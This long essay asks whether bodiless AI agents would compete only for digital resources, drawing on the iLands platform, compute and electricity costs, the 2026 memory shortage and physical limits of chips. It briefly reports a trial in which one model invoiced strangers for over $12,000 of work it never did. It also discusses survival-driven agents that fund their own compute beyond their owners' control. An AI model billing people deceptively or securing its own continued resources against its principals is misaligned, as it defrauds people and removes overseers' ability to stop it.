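# Would AIs without bodies stay digital? Embodiment and competition for resources among AI agents

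## The question and the terms it needs

A digital agent is an AI system that pursues tasks or goals through software and has no body of its own. It acts by writing messages and code, calling on other programs and, increasingly, spending money. Writers on AI disagree about what such agents would compete for if they became numerous and operated with little human help. Some think an AI without a body has no reason to acquire one, so digital agents would compete for computing power and leave the physical world to humans. Others reply that computing is itself physical, and that almost any lasting goal gives an agent some reason to seek energy, metal and land.

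### An agent that pays for its own chips

A small version of this situation already exists on iLands, an online platform where people create AI agents and leave them to find work. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes how these agents email journalists, lawyers and academics offering small services, such as checking the facts in an article for $20. The earnings can go towards the agents' own compute, or processing capacity, which engineers usually measure in operations or hours of chip use.

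In a statement that the journalist Smith (2026) reposted, iLands founder Kaixin Tang calls the platform's tokens "basically metabolism" and values roughly 1,000 of them at a dollar of compute. According to the statement, a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and the average agent spends about 230 a day, so the opening balance lasts about two to six weeks. An agent that runs out goes dormant but can recover. For *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026) commissioned an essay from one of these agents. If the whole eight-dollar fee went into the agent's balance, it covered about five more weeks at the average rate. Tang counted some 27,000 agents in early September 2026, and by October 23 iLands listed 77,508 as active.

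Few agents of this sort cover their costs. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the break-even condition as E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period and C is its spending in that period on model calls, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees and failed attempts. They cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts, and a model that can run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. The two figures belong to different systems, but they suggest that an agent could make a small profit or a small loss.

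In one direct trial, reported in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs repeated an earlier experiment of its own. It gave each of seven leading models $300 and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. The models spent around $2,800 on model calls and $360 on purchases, and earned nothing. One invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. According to Tang, iLands also pays much of its agents' running costs.

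Suppose an agent does have a few thousand dollars left after covering its costs. It could rent more chips to work faster or run extra copies of itself, or it could buy a robot. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify economies of AI agents partly by how separate they are from the human economy. They expect the one now emerging to be highly permeable, with value moving easily between the two. So if the agent would always choose chips over the robot, the reason must be what it needs or what it is trying to do.

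### The staying-digital claim

The staying-digital claim is that AIs without bodies would seek and compete for digital resources only. The reasoning has three premises.

1. An agent without a body has no bodily needs.
2. An agent acquires a body only to meet a need or goal.
3. What a digital agent needs is digital.

Therefore a digital agent stays digital, and its competitors are other digital agents.

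Premise 1 is about things like food, warmth and protection from injury. Premise 2 is about the agent's own choices, so a company that installs its agent in a robot for the company's reasons is not a counterexample. An agent with no bodily needs may still have a goal that a body would serve, and premise 2 allows for that. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which has to cover whatever the agent needs for any of its goals, as well as whatever keeps it running. For example, an agent whose task is to manage a farm needs water and seed.

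The word "digital" in premise 3 is also ambiguous, because compute reaches the agent as an online service but comes from a building full of chips. The conclusion combines two claims, that AIs would stay digital and that they wouldn't compete with people, and the first could be true without the second. An agent that never wants a body might still bid against a town for electricity, so showing that AIs would have no use for robots doesn't rule out such competition.

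### Butler's machines and Farmer and Belin's organisms

Parts of this reasoning are older than software. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*. According to the book chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he had obtained *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in the colony. The letter treats machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people plays the role that natural selection plays among plants and animals. Butler imagined the machines of the far future as free of ambition and avarice, with "the contentment of a spirit that knows no wants".

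That is close to premise 1. But Butler's contented machines still need food, and they depend on people to feed them, repair them, and build new ones. Butler inferred that machines would treat people kindly, much as he thought people treated horses and dogs, because each needed the other. He expected this dependence to last until machines could reproduce without human help, which he thought very remote.

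Machines' dependence on people is a weak reason to expect them to be kind to us. A farmer who depends on sheep has a reason to maintain the flock but may still slaughter any particular sheep. Butler himself ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, build a mathematical model around his conjecture and find a similar gap between dependence and helpfulness. An AI lineage, meaning a line of AI systems descended from one another by copying, retraining or modification, can rely on human resources without gaining any edge over its rivals by helping people, since the rivals share the benefits. In the main case they study, helping gives a lineage an advantage only if people favor the helpful systems when they restore AIs after a failure, and only while the lineage still needs people to restore it.

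In *Artificial Life* (1990), J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, extended the subject to computers. They wrote the essay for a symposium and published it in a book in 1991. They expected that within fifty to a hundred years, organisms designed by humans would reproduce and evolve into something else. Their nearest existing example was the computer virus, which copies itself but evolves only when programmers change it. They thought this dependence would fade in stages. At first, people would modify the designs for commercial purposes, benefiting both themselves and the organisms. As the organisms became more intelligent, they would gain control over their own designs. Economic and political pressure would keep raising their abilities to the human level or beyond, which "may engender competition with humans".

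Farmer and Belin never specify what that competition would be about. They write that an artificial organism might consist of carbon compounds, of metal and silicon, or only of patterns of electrons in a computer, but they give no argument that organisms living in computers would stay there. They do observe that when a medium can hold a great deal of information, patterns tend to appear that spread by taking over the medium's resources. Under the staying-digital claim, which is a bold answer to the question they left open, software would compete only with other software, and only inside the medium.

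### Four things that "embodiment" can mean

The word "embodiment" can mislead because it conflates four things that an agent can have separately. Butler's machines, for example, want nothing but still need feeding.

An agent has a body when it continuously controls a physical machine to sense and move things. The machine does not have to look like a person. In The Technium's *The Need For a Body*, Kevin Kelly suggests that a body could resemble a vehicle or a building, or be "spread over many machines, with thousands of sensors". The computers that an agent runs on are physical, but they do not count as its body.

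An agent can control machines at a distance without having a body. It might book an hour on a laboratory robot or send a drone its route, and afterwards have no more control over the machine than any other customer. One iLands agent offered Koebler descriptions of what it saw through surveillance cameras that cities had left open to the internet. If the offer was genuine, the agent could watch streets in several cities without having a body in any of them. The difference between remote control and having a body is a matter of degree. An agent that directed the same fleet of drones all day, and shared control with nobody, would in effect have a body made up of those drones.

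Every digital agent also depends on a substrate, meaning the hardware, power and cooling it runs on. Farmer and Belin point out that a biological virus has no metabolism of its own and uses its host's. A computer virus similarly uses the computer's electricity, turning it into heat as it copies itself. Tang makes the same comparison in the remark about tokens and metabolism, but adds a price.

Last, an agent may have learned from bodily experience, its own or other machines', even if it controls no body now. The Technium essay mentions the view that an AI needs a body once, to learn concepts such as cause and effect, and can then pass on what it learned to any number of minds without bodies.

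The staying-digital claim denies only that digital agents would acquire bodies of their own and compete for physical resources. The agents may still have learned from robots, and they all have a physical substrate. Much confusion comes from mixing up these senses of embodiment. The objection that every AI is already physical is about the substrate, and doesn't show that an AI would have any reason to want a robot. An AI that has no use for a robot may still need physical resources.

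The staying-digital claim is separate from an older debate about whether intelligence requires a body. For much of the twentieth century, AI researchers treated thought as the manipulation of symbols, which needs no body. Early robots that worked this way coped badly with messy surroundings, and supporters of "embodied cognition" came to argue that sensing, acting and thinking are a single process. New Atlas' *Will AI need a body to come close to human-like intelligence?* quotes one of them, the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer: "There is no algorithmic ether in which brains arise." That debate concerns what it takes to produce a capable mind, while the staying-digital claim begins with an agent that is already capable and has no body. Such agents exist. Qu and colleagues cite a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, which Anthropic's agents wrote with little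 human guidance. The older debate still matters here because, if some skills come only through bodily experience, an agent that needed those skills would have a reason to get a body, though perhaps only for a while.

### Goals, resources and ways of competing

Such a reason would be instrumental. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. ("Wants" here means only that the agent reliably acts to bring the thing about, whether or not it has feelings.) If an agent's final goal is to write good novels, its tokens are instrumental, because it cannot write without them. A body could be either kind of goal. Someone could build an agent that wanted to walk on a beach for its own sake, but an agent might also want a robot only for the work the robot could do. Behaviour alone does not always show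 which kind of goal an agent has. When an iLands agent asks a stranger for money, it may be pursuing tokens for their own sake, as a means to some project, or because its creator's instructions led it to.

Whether two agents compete depends on what they use. A resource is rival if one user cannot use it while another is using it. An hour of a chip's full capacity and a kilowatt-hour of electricity are rival, but a computer program is not, because any number of machines can hold copies of it. Two copies of the same agent can therefore share all their files, but each still needs its own compute, so easy copying increases competition for compute.

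In ecology, a niche is the set of resources and conditions a population depends on. The niche of the iLands agents includes chips and electricity, the platform's servers, working email accounts and people willing to pay. Those people are already in short supply. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness and welfare, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week, most of them asking for money in some way. His attention is a rival resource, and it is hard to describe as digital. Lo and Zhao likewise list capital and attention alongside computing among the things AI lineages compete for. Premise 3 already looks too narrow for these agents, even without considering land or metal.

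Populations can compete in two ways. In exploitation, one user draws down a shared resource and leaves less for the others, even if they never meet. In interference, one hinders another directly, for example by attacking it or keeping it away from the resource. Farmer and Belin describe two miniature worlds in which programs compete in these ways. In the game Core War, programs compete for a computer's memory, and the winner is the one that fills most of it with copies of itself. A program that writes over its opponent's instructions is interfering with it. VENUS, a simulation that Steen Rasmussen and colleagues developed from the game, adds resources that arrive at each memory location at a steady rate. A program can run only where enough resources have accumulated, so it may stall in a crowded region even if no other program damages its code.

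Sebo's inbox is a case of exploitation, because each message uses up some of his patience and leaves less for the next agent. If one agent reported the others as spammers, that would be interference. Competition between AIs and people could take either form. Exploitation requires no hostility, since an agent can outbid a household for electricity without knowing that the household exists.

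## What digital agents compete for, and what it is made of

An iLands agent pays in tokens for whatever keeps it running and never deals with a power company or a chip factory. The agent's side of this purchase fits well with premise 3 of the staying-digital claim, that what a digital agent needs is digital. But somebody has to buy the chips, memory and electricity that the agent runs on, in markets where phone makers and households also buy them.

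### Eight resources

| Resource | Is it rival? | Who allocates it today | What physical stock limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing time | Yes, once a chip is full | Cloud companies, through prices and quotas | Processors and the factories that make them |
| Memory | Yes | Cloud companies, within the machines they rent out | Memory chips |
| Storage | Yes, though the files are not | Cloud companies, by the gigabyte | Disk drives and flash chips |
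| Bandwidth | Only when a link is busy | Network operators | Cables, switches and radio spectrum |
| Electricity | Yes | Utilities and grid operators | Power stations, transformers and lines |
| Data | No | Whoever controls access | The drives that hold it, and the people and instruments that produce it |
| Money | Yes | Customers, owners and platforms | None directly |
| Human attention | Yes | Each person, with help from spam filters | Waking hours |

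Agents compete for processing time on a chip only when the chip is full. A chip can hold one copy of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and use it to process many requests at once, so a second agent on a half-idle chip barely slows the first. Once the chip is full, each new request has to wait or slow the others down. Unused processing time can't be saved for later.

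Agents that run on the same model can share one copy of its weights in memory, but each needs room for its own working context, which holds the instructions, documents and results it is currently using. The context for a long task can fill gigabytes. A thousand identical agents with identical files would therefore still compete for memory whenever they were doing different things. Storage is much cheaper than memory, so a dormant iLands agent, which needs only a small part of a drive and no processor, costs little to keep.

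Agents hardly ever buy electricity directly. The owner of the data centre contracts with a utility, or builds a power plant, and includes the cost in the price of compute. That price usually covers bandwidth too.

Data is the exception, because any number of agents can read the same file. But a website's owner can charge for access or refuse it, and some information, such as a tip about a share price, loses its value once a rival has it. Fresh data also has a physical source. An agent that sells weather forecasts depends on weather stations, even if it only receives their readings.

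Money is rival, because two agents can't spend the same dollar, but no physical stock limits how much of it there is. The amount of money is therefore a poor measure of the resources available to the agents. If iLands doubled every agent's tokens, the agents could not all do twice as much work unless the company also rented more chips. Otherwise, they would wait longer or prices would rise.

Of the eight resources, human attention is the hardest to expand. Manufacturers can build more chips, but a person has about sixteen waking hours a day no matter how many agents send them email.

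### Copies and the chips that run them

Software can look exempt from scarcity because it is so easy to copy. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several ways a language model could reproduce, the simplest of which is to copy the file that holds its weights. This produces an exact copy, leaves the original unchanged, and takes no more work than copying any other file. A one-terabyte file, about the size of a large model, crosses a ten-gigabit network link in under 15 minutes.

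But the new file does nothing until someone loads it onto chips and supplies them with power. Hintze points out that language models, like all organisms, need energy and an environment that they do not make. Large models are also expensive to train, store and run, so Hintze thinks a current one would be easy to detect if it spread.

Suppose an agent rents one chip, keeps it fully busy, and makes a copy of itself without renting another. The two agents must now share the chip's processing time. They may get more done by working on separate problems, but together they can't do more computing than the original did. Copying increases the total amount of computing only if there are idle chips to use or the copy can pay for its own. Otherwise, if a population of agents doubles, each agent runs at half its former speed on average.

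### One month of a working agent

Qu and colleagues collected figures on agent economics, including one for a model that can run for about a dollar an hour. If an agent spent that dollar on its own chip and worked without a break, it would cost about $730 a month, since an average month has 730 hours.

The chip might be an Nvidia H100, a 2022 design that draws up to 700 watts. Adding its share of the power for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling brings the total to roughly a kilowatt. At that rate, the agent uses about 730 kilowatt-hours a month, somewhat less than an average American home. Nearly all of this becomes heat, about as much as a small electric heater running day and night, and the cooling system has to carry it out of the building. One kilowatt is only a round figure, because the shares of a data centre's electricity that go to servers, storage, networking and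 cooling vary greatly between types of site, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*.

Construction costs offer a check on the price. Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, about 60% of it for servers. That is $38,000 for the one kilowatt the agent uses. If servers last five years and everything else lasts fifteen, the agent's share comes to about $380 a month for servers and $84 for buildings, power equipment and cooling. Electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour adds $73. That leaves $193 of the $730 monthly price for staff, interest, idle hours and profit.

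The lifetimes and the electricity price are assumptions. A new site would hold newer chips, which do more work and rent for more, so a dollar an hour is near the low end. At two dollars an hour, the agent's bill would double but its electricity use would stay the same. Either way, the agent pays several times as much for hardware as for energy. To cut its bill, an agent would first look for cheaper chips or for other agents to share a chip with, and could easily ignore electricity.

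Land is harder to estimate because building density varies between sites. At four square kilometres per gigawatt, which is only a plausible round number, the agent takes up four square metres. Its power supply could need far more land. A solar farm yields roughly 5 to 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night, so a steady kilowatt would take 100 to 200 square metres, plus batteries. A gas plant would need much less land, but it would also need wells and pipelines.

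A million such agents would need a million times as much of everything:

| | One agent, one month | A million agents, one year |
|---|---|---|
| Rental bill | $730 | $8.8 billion |
| Electricity | 730 kilowatt-hours | 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours (8.8 terawatt-hours, or TWh) |
| Chips in use | 1 | 1 million |
| Construction cost of the capacity | $38,000 | $38 billion |
| Land for the data centre | 4 square metres | 4 square kilometres |
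| Land for solar power, if used | 100–200 square metres | 100–200 square kilometres |

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. The million agents would add 1.8% to that. The IEA also estimates that answering all the world's conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would take under 4 TWh, less than half of what the agents would use. The agents would also need at least a twentieth of a year's supply of chips, since Deloitte's *semiconductor industry outlook* estimates that fewer than 20 million of the chips sold in 2026 are for generative AI. If data centres did nothing else, their 2025 electricity would run about 55 million of these agents, or one for every 150 people.

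Most agents today use far less. An average iLands agent spends about 23 cents a day, or $7 a month, by Tang's figures. At the same ratio of money to electricity, that buys 7 kilowatt-hours a month, which is about what each agent would use if a hundred of them shared the chip. A million such agents would draw about ten megawatts instead of a gigawatt, and the 77,508 that iLands listed in October would draw less than one megawatt. The real figures are probably higher, because the platform pays part of its agents' costs. Even so, the amount of work agents do matters much more than their number.

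AI is becoming more energy-efficient, but its total energy use has not fallen so far. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. But reasoning, video and agentic tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply, and use is growing quickly. If a chip does ten times as much work for the same rent, an agent with a long list of projects may complete more of them instead of renting fewer chips.

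### The competition for electricity and memory

According to the IEA, data-centre electricity use rose 17% in 2025, and use at AI-focused sites rose 50%. World consumption was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7% of the total. They accounted for roughly 8% of the year's growth in world consumption. In the IEA's central projection, data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world demand.

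These shares are small worldwide, but data centres are large and concentrated, and they use the same regional power lines and generators as nearby towns. The equipment is scarce too. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines as bottlenecks, with timelines of several years. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. Some American developers are building gas plants on site instead of waiting for the grid, although the IEA calculates that a reliable supply then requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand.

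This does not always hurt households, because a large, steady customer can lower the average price in a region with spare capacity by spreading the fixed costs of plants and lines over more sales. The same customer can push prices up if supply is tight. The IEA also stresses that regulators decide who pays for new lines and power plants, so the effect on households depends partly on policy.

The losers are easier to identify in the competition for memory. Data centres and consumer devices both need DRAM, a computer's working memory, and NAND, the flash chips that store files. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate production and have moved much of it to high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside AI processors. The market research firm IDC (2025) calls this "a zero-sum game" because a silicon wafer used to make memory for an AI processor can't be used for a phone or a laptop.

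A year later, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took up about half of all DRAM and NAND capacity, according to an IDC forecast described in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). IDC expects phone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027, and the average phone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. It expects PC shipments to fall by 13.9% and then by 11.2%.

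Buyers of cheap phones lose the most. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. Apple's shipments should fall 2.8% in 2027, while shipments of Android phones, which include most of the cheap ones, should fall 15.8%. This is exploitation in the ecologist's sense, since the companies that build data centres simply pay more for the same wafers.

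Prices have risen much faster than output. Deloitte reports that the cost of DRAM for AI servers roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, and expects a fourfold rise over the year. It cites a forecast that memory sales will pass $1 trillion in 2027, up from $230 billion in 2025, and attributes most of the growth to higher prices. A memory factory takes three to five years to build and bring to full production. Deloitte expects the new supply in 2029 or 2030, while IDC, according to Gangwar, expects some relief in the second half of 2028.

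Besides physical limits, IDC (2026) blames the shortage on "deliberate supply discipline", meaning that the main producers have put profit ahead of volume. So any estimate of how many agents the world's chips can support depends partly on how much a few manufacturers decide to produce.

### Companies competing for AI, and AIs competing for themselves

The bidders in these markets are companies. *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis* (Mochizuki, 2026) reported that Tesla, Apple and a dozen other large corporations had said since the start of the year that the DRAM shortage would constrain production. That June, American trade associations for telecoms firms, carmakers, medical device makers and retailers asked the Trump administration to act on the shortage (CSIS, *AI Has a Memory Problem*). They complained about demand from AI data centres, whose owners order memory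 because they expect customers to pay for AI. An AI with no preference about its own future would create the same demand, as long as people wanted to use it.

The 2026 shortages are therefore evidence that AI and other uses draw on the same physical stocks, but not that AI agents want those stocks. A steelworks also uses electricity without wanting it, but people sometimes conflate use with desire when they say that AI is already taking our electricity.

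Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, make a similar distinction between two designs. They argue that most agents will be proxies for people or organisations. The owner controls when a proxy runs, how it gets its energy, who maintains it and when it shuts down, and benefits from its decisions. Two proxies may compete hard for a job or a concert ticket, but the conflict is between the people they represent. A survival-driven agent would instead hold its own resources, acquire its own energy and perhaps compete with humans. Yang and Zhai think such agents are unlikely to predominate, because they would be risky and of little economic use.

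That is a prediction about what people will choose to build, and platforms like iLands make it less certain. An iLands agent's earnings can go towards its own compute, so it is not quite a proxy. But it doesn't control its supply, because the company sets what a token buys and could close the platform. One test of where an agent falls between the two designs is what would happen if its owner stopped paying. A proxy's demand for compute would end, while a self-supporting agent's would continue for as long as it had income and a cloud company was willing to sell to it. Few agents could support themselves now, given that all seven models in the Bottleneck Labs trial ran up costs and earned nothing.

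The difference affects what people can do about the competition. When a company orders too much memory, investors can cut its funding and regulators can limit its grid connection. Those methods might still work on a self-supporting agent, through the companies that host it, but nobody could end its demand by persuading an owner that the agent was a bad investment.

### What is left of premise 3

Premise 3 accurately describes what many agents deal with. An agent that writes software or answers questions can get everything it needs from online services, and it encounters scarcity as a higher price, a longer queue or a quota. The farm-managing agent remains an exception. But the premise is false as a description of where those services come from, because each hour of work uses part of a chip and some electricity.

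The staying-digital claim has two halves: that agents would have no use for robots, and that they would compete only with one another. The first may hold as long as agents can order what they need online, but the second also requires the supplies behind those orders to be separate from everyone else's, and at present they aren't. Deloitte estimates that memory makes up about a quarter of the cost of components in some high-end server racks, which comes to some $5,700 of the working agent's $38,000. If memory prices doubled, the agent's bill would rise by about 13 cents an hour, which it might accept or offset by taking on a little more work. The same increase could end production of a cheap phone, and neither the agent nor the person who wanted the phone would have any sign of the other.

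A defender of the claim could answer that this rivalry is temporary, because high prices encourage manufacturers to build factories and power plants, and once supply catches up, the agents' demand takes nothing from anyone. This is reasonable if demand grows slowly, and the IEA's point about spare generating capacity supports it. It is weaker if demand can grow faster than supply. A software population can double as soon as there are chips to run it, but a memory factory takes years to build, so shortages could return each time supply caught up.

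Governments or cloud companies could also keep the competition digital, whatever the agents wanted, by reserving a fixed amount of power and chips for AI agents and enforcing that limit. Extra agents would then slow one another down without taking more power or chips from people. Without such a limit, an agent that understood its running costs would have some reason to care about power stations and chip factories, even if it never wanted a body.

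## How physical limits differ for computers and organisms

How much an agent would care about power stations depends on the physical limits of its hardware. Computers and organisms both need energy and have to get rid of heat, but a person and a current AI system are very different in most other ways.

| Limit | A person | A current AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts for the brain, about 100 for the whole body | 1,800–2,300 watts for a chip, up to 227 kilowatts for a rack |
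| Signal speed | Up to about 100 metres per second in nerves | About 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre |
| Fastest rhythm | A few hundred nerve impulses per second | 2.4 billion clock cycles per second |
| Temperature | Within a few degrees of 37°C inside the body | Coolant enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C |
| Water | Two or three litres a day | From almost none to 27 litres a day per kilowatt |
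| Oxygen | Brain damage within minutes without it | None |
| Repair | Continuous, using material from food | Technicians replace parts |
| Lifespan | About 73 years on average | Around five years for a server, no fixed limit for software |
| Backup | None | A complete copy in minutes |
| Distance between parts | One body | Thousands of kilometres, if the parts exchange little data |
| Reproduction | Nine months, then a childhood | Minutes for software, months for chips, years for factories |

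### Energy

The human brain runs on about 20 watts (Wang, 2026, *How does the brain do more with less energy?*). NVIDIA's Rubin AI chip, now in full production, uses about a hundred times as much. It runs at 1,800 or 2,300 watts, depending on a software setting (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*). A rack holds 72 of these chips. The cooling described in Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* can remove 227 kilowatts of heat per rack, about as much power as 11,000 brains use.

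The power use of a brain and a computer rack is harder to compare now that a rack can serve thousands of users at once, while a brain serves one person. The comparison was simpler for older systems such as the 2016 version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because all its power went into a single game. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) estimates that this version needed about 164 kilowatts to play against a 20-watt human brain.

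Energy per word is a fairer measure. Language models read and write in word fragments, which engineers call tokens (unrelated to the iLands currency). For one openly available model, NVIDIA projects that Rubin racks will produce more than a million fragments per second for each megawatt, so each fragment would take a joule or less. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces about three fragments per second, and each takes 6 joules if we count only the brain or 30 if we count the whole body. The machine uses less energy per fragment, but not necessarily for a whole task, because a model may write thousands of fragments of reasoning before a short answer.

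### How far chips are from Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information. A computer erases a bit by putting a memory cell into a known state, such as 0, whatever the cell held before. Two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy falls, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. The computer must therefore release at least kT ln 2 of heat per erased bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives this minimum, called Landauer's limit, as 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin (27°C). At 3 kelvin it is a hundredth of that.

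Nvidia's Rubin chip can do 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. If it reaches that speed at 1,800 watts, each operation uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 18 million times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit. By the formulas in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, a 4-bit operation erases roughly four to eight bits, so the chip uses two to five million times the minimum energy needed to erase that many bits. The figures for a 100-megawatt data centre in ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) work out to 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, a little more than for the chip alone.

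Most of this gap comes from energy used for things other than erasing bits. Moving data is among the most energy-intensive steps in a modern processor, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, nearly two billion times Landauer's limit. Even an ideal silicon chip would stay well above the limit, because a transistor needs 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to hold a bit reliably, each operation switches at least 30 transistors, and the wires between them need charging. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional silicon could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. That is about 240 times Rubin's rated figure, but each operation would still take about 70,000 times Landauer's limit for one bit.

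That leaves room for large improvements, which weakens the argument in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. The paper argues that a superintelligent AI is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because its computations would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. It compares, for example, a 12-watt brain with Frontier, a 21-megawatt supercomputer that does about 80 billion operations per joule. But that figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, and AI can use much lower precision. Rubin does 19 trillion 4-bit operations per joule.

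Estimates of the brain's efficiency vary enormously. Ma and Guo, in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, calculate from a model that Landauer's limit for the brain's information handling is about 2.37 watts. According to earlier experimental data, the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, so it would be 79% efficient. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* instead estimates that the brain does 10¹⁶ calculations per second on 10 watts, which means each calculation uses about 350,000 times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as erasing information. Ma and Guo assume that each new electrical waveform completely overwrites the old one, and their figure implies that the brain erases nearly 10²¹ bits per second, or about ten billion per second for every neuron. That seems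 far too many for cells that fire at most a few hundred times a second. If one of the brain's calculations is worth one 4-bit operation, the *Scenarios* estimate implies that the brain does about 50 times as much per joule as Rubin, but less than an ideal silicon chip would.

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer loses information. Swapping two bits loses none, because a second swap restores them, and *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) gives swapping as an example of an operation with no minimum energy requirement. A computer built from such reversible steps could in principle use less energy than the limit, but today's AI chips aren't built this way.

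### Heat, water and air

Nearly all the energy a chip or brain uses becomes heat. In air hotter than human skin, about 35°C, a person can lose heat only by sweating. If the air is also humid enough, sweat stops evaporating and the person eventually dies.

Computers can run hotter than that. Coolant enters Rubin racks at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C, according to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026). Outdoor air is almost always cooler than this, so in many climates large outdoor radiators can cool the liquid without refrigeration. A rack running at 227 kilowatts needs five or six litres of coolant per second, more than a resting heart pumps in a minute.

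The same change reduces the need for water. Conventional cooling towers evaporate it, and Parker puts their use at 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year. At that rate, the one-kilowatt agent described earlier would use 27 litres a day, about ten times what a person drinks. A closed loop of warm coolant uses almost no water. These numbers were published by NVIDIA, which sells these servers. They apply to favourable climates and leave out the water that power stations use.

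Computers also don't need oxygen, although the technicians who maintain them do. These differences have led some people to think that AI would be better off away from Earth. The forum post *AI and Planet Earth are incompatible* (archeon, 2023) recommends the Moon partly because it has no water or weather, but on Earth air and water carry heat away from computers.

### Why space is a difficult place to cool a computer

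Computers are harder to cool in space than people often assume. Space is cold, but a vacuum is an excellent insulator, which is why vacuum flasks keep coffee hot. With no air or water to carry heat away, a computer can lose heat only by radiation.

An ideal surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 kelvin, that is 459 watts per square metre, so one megawatt of computing would need about 2,200 square metres of radiator, or eight tennis courts, if only one side radiates. A panel that radiates from both sides could be half that size. Hotter radiators can be much smaller because output rises with the fourth power of temperature. At 50°C, the middle of Rubin's coolant range, one side radiates 618 watts per square metre, which reduces the area needed to about 1,600 square metres.

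Real radiators perform worse than ideal ones, and they must be kept out of direct sunlight. Sunlight near Earth delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so a black panel facing the Sun at 300 kelvin would absorb more heat than it gave off. The computers also need sunlight for power, and solar panels that convert a quarter of it would cover about 2,900 square metres per megawatt, an area broadly similar to that of the radiators. A data centre in orbit can be cooled, but only with a large structure, while one on the ground can use air and water.

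Running a computer at 3 kelvin instead of 300 lowers its Landauer limit a hundredfold, but on Earth refrigeration would cancel the gain. Even an ideal refrigerator would use 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin, for a total of 100 joules. Deep space is already at about 2.7 kelvin, so a computer there could in principle do without the refrigerator. But a surface at 3 kelvin loses only about 1.5 millionths of a watt per square metre to its surroundings, so shedding one megawatt would take a radiator nearly the size of Texas. A cold computer in space would therefore have to be extremely slow or extremely large. Current chips would gain little from a lower limit anyway, since they are millions of times above it.

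### Signal speed and distance between parts

The Rubin chip's clock ticks 2.38 billion times a second, while nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) infers from such differences that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware.

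Current models are nowhere near a million times faster, and one reason is memory. A language model has to read its weights from memory to produce each word fragment. NVIDIA's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read up to 22 terabytes per second, so reading all of it once takes 13 milliseconds. A model that filled one chip's memory and used every weight each time could write at most 76 fragments per second for a single user. Engineers raise this limit by spreading the model over many chips, which read their shares at the same time, and by designing models that use only some of their weights for each fragment. NVIDIA projects speeds of up to several hundred fragments per second for one user, roughly a hundred times as fast as a person speaks.

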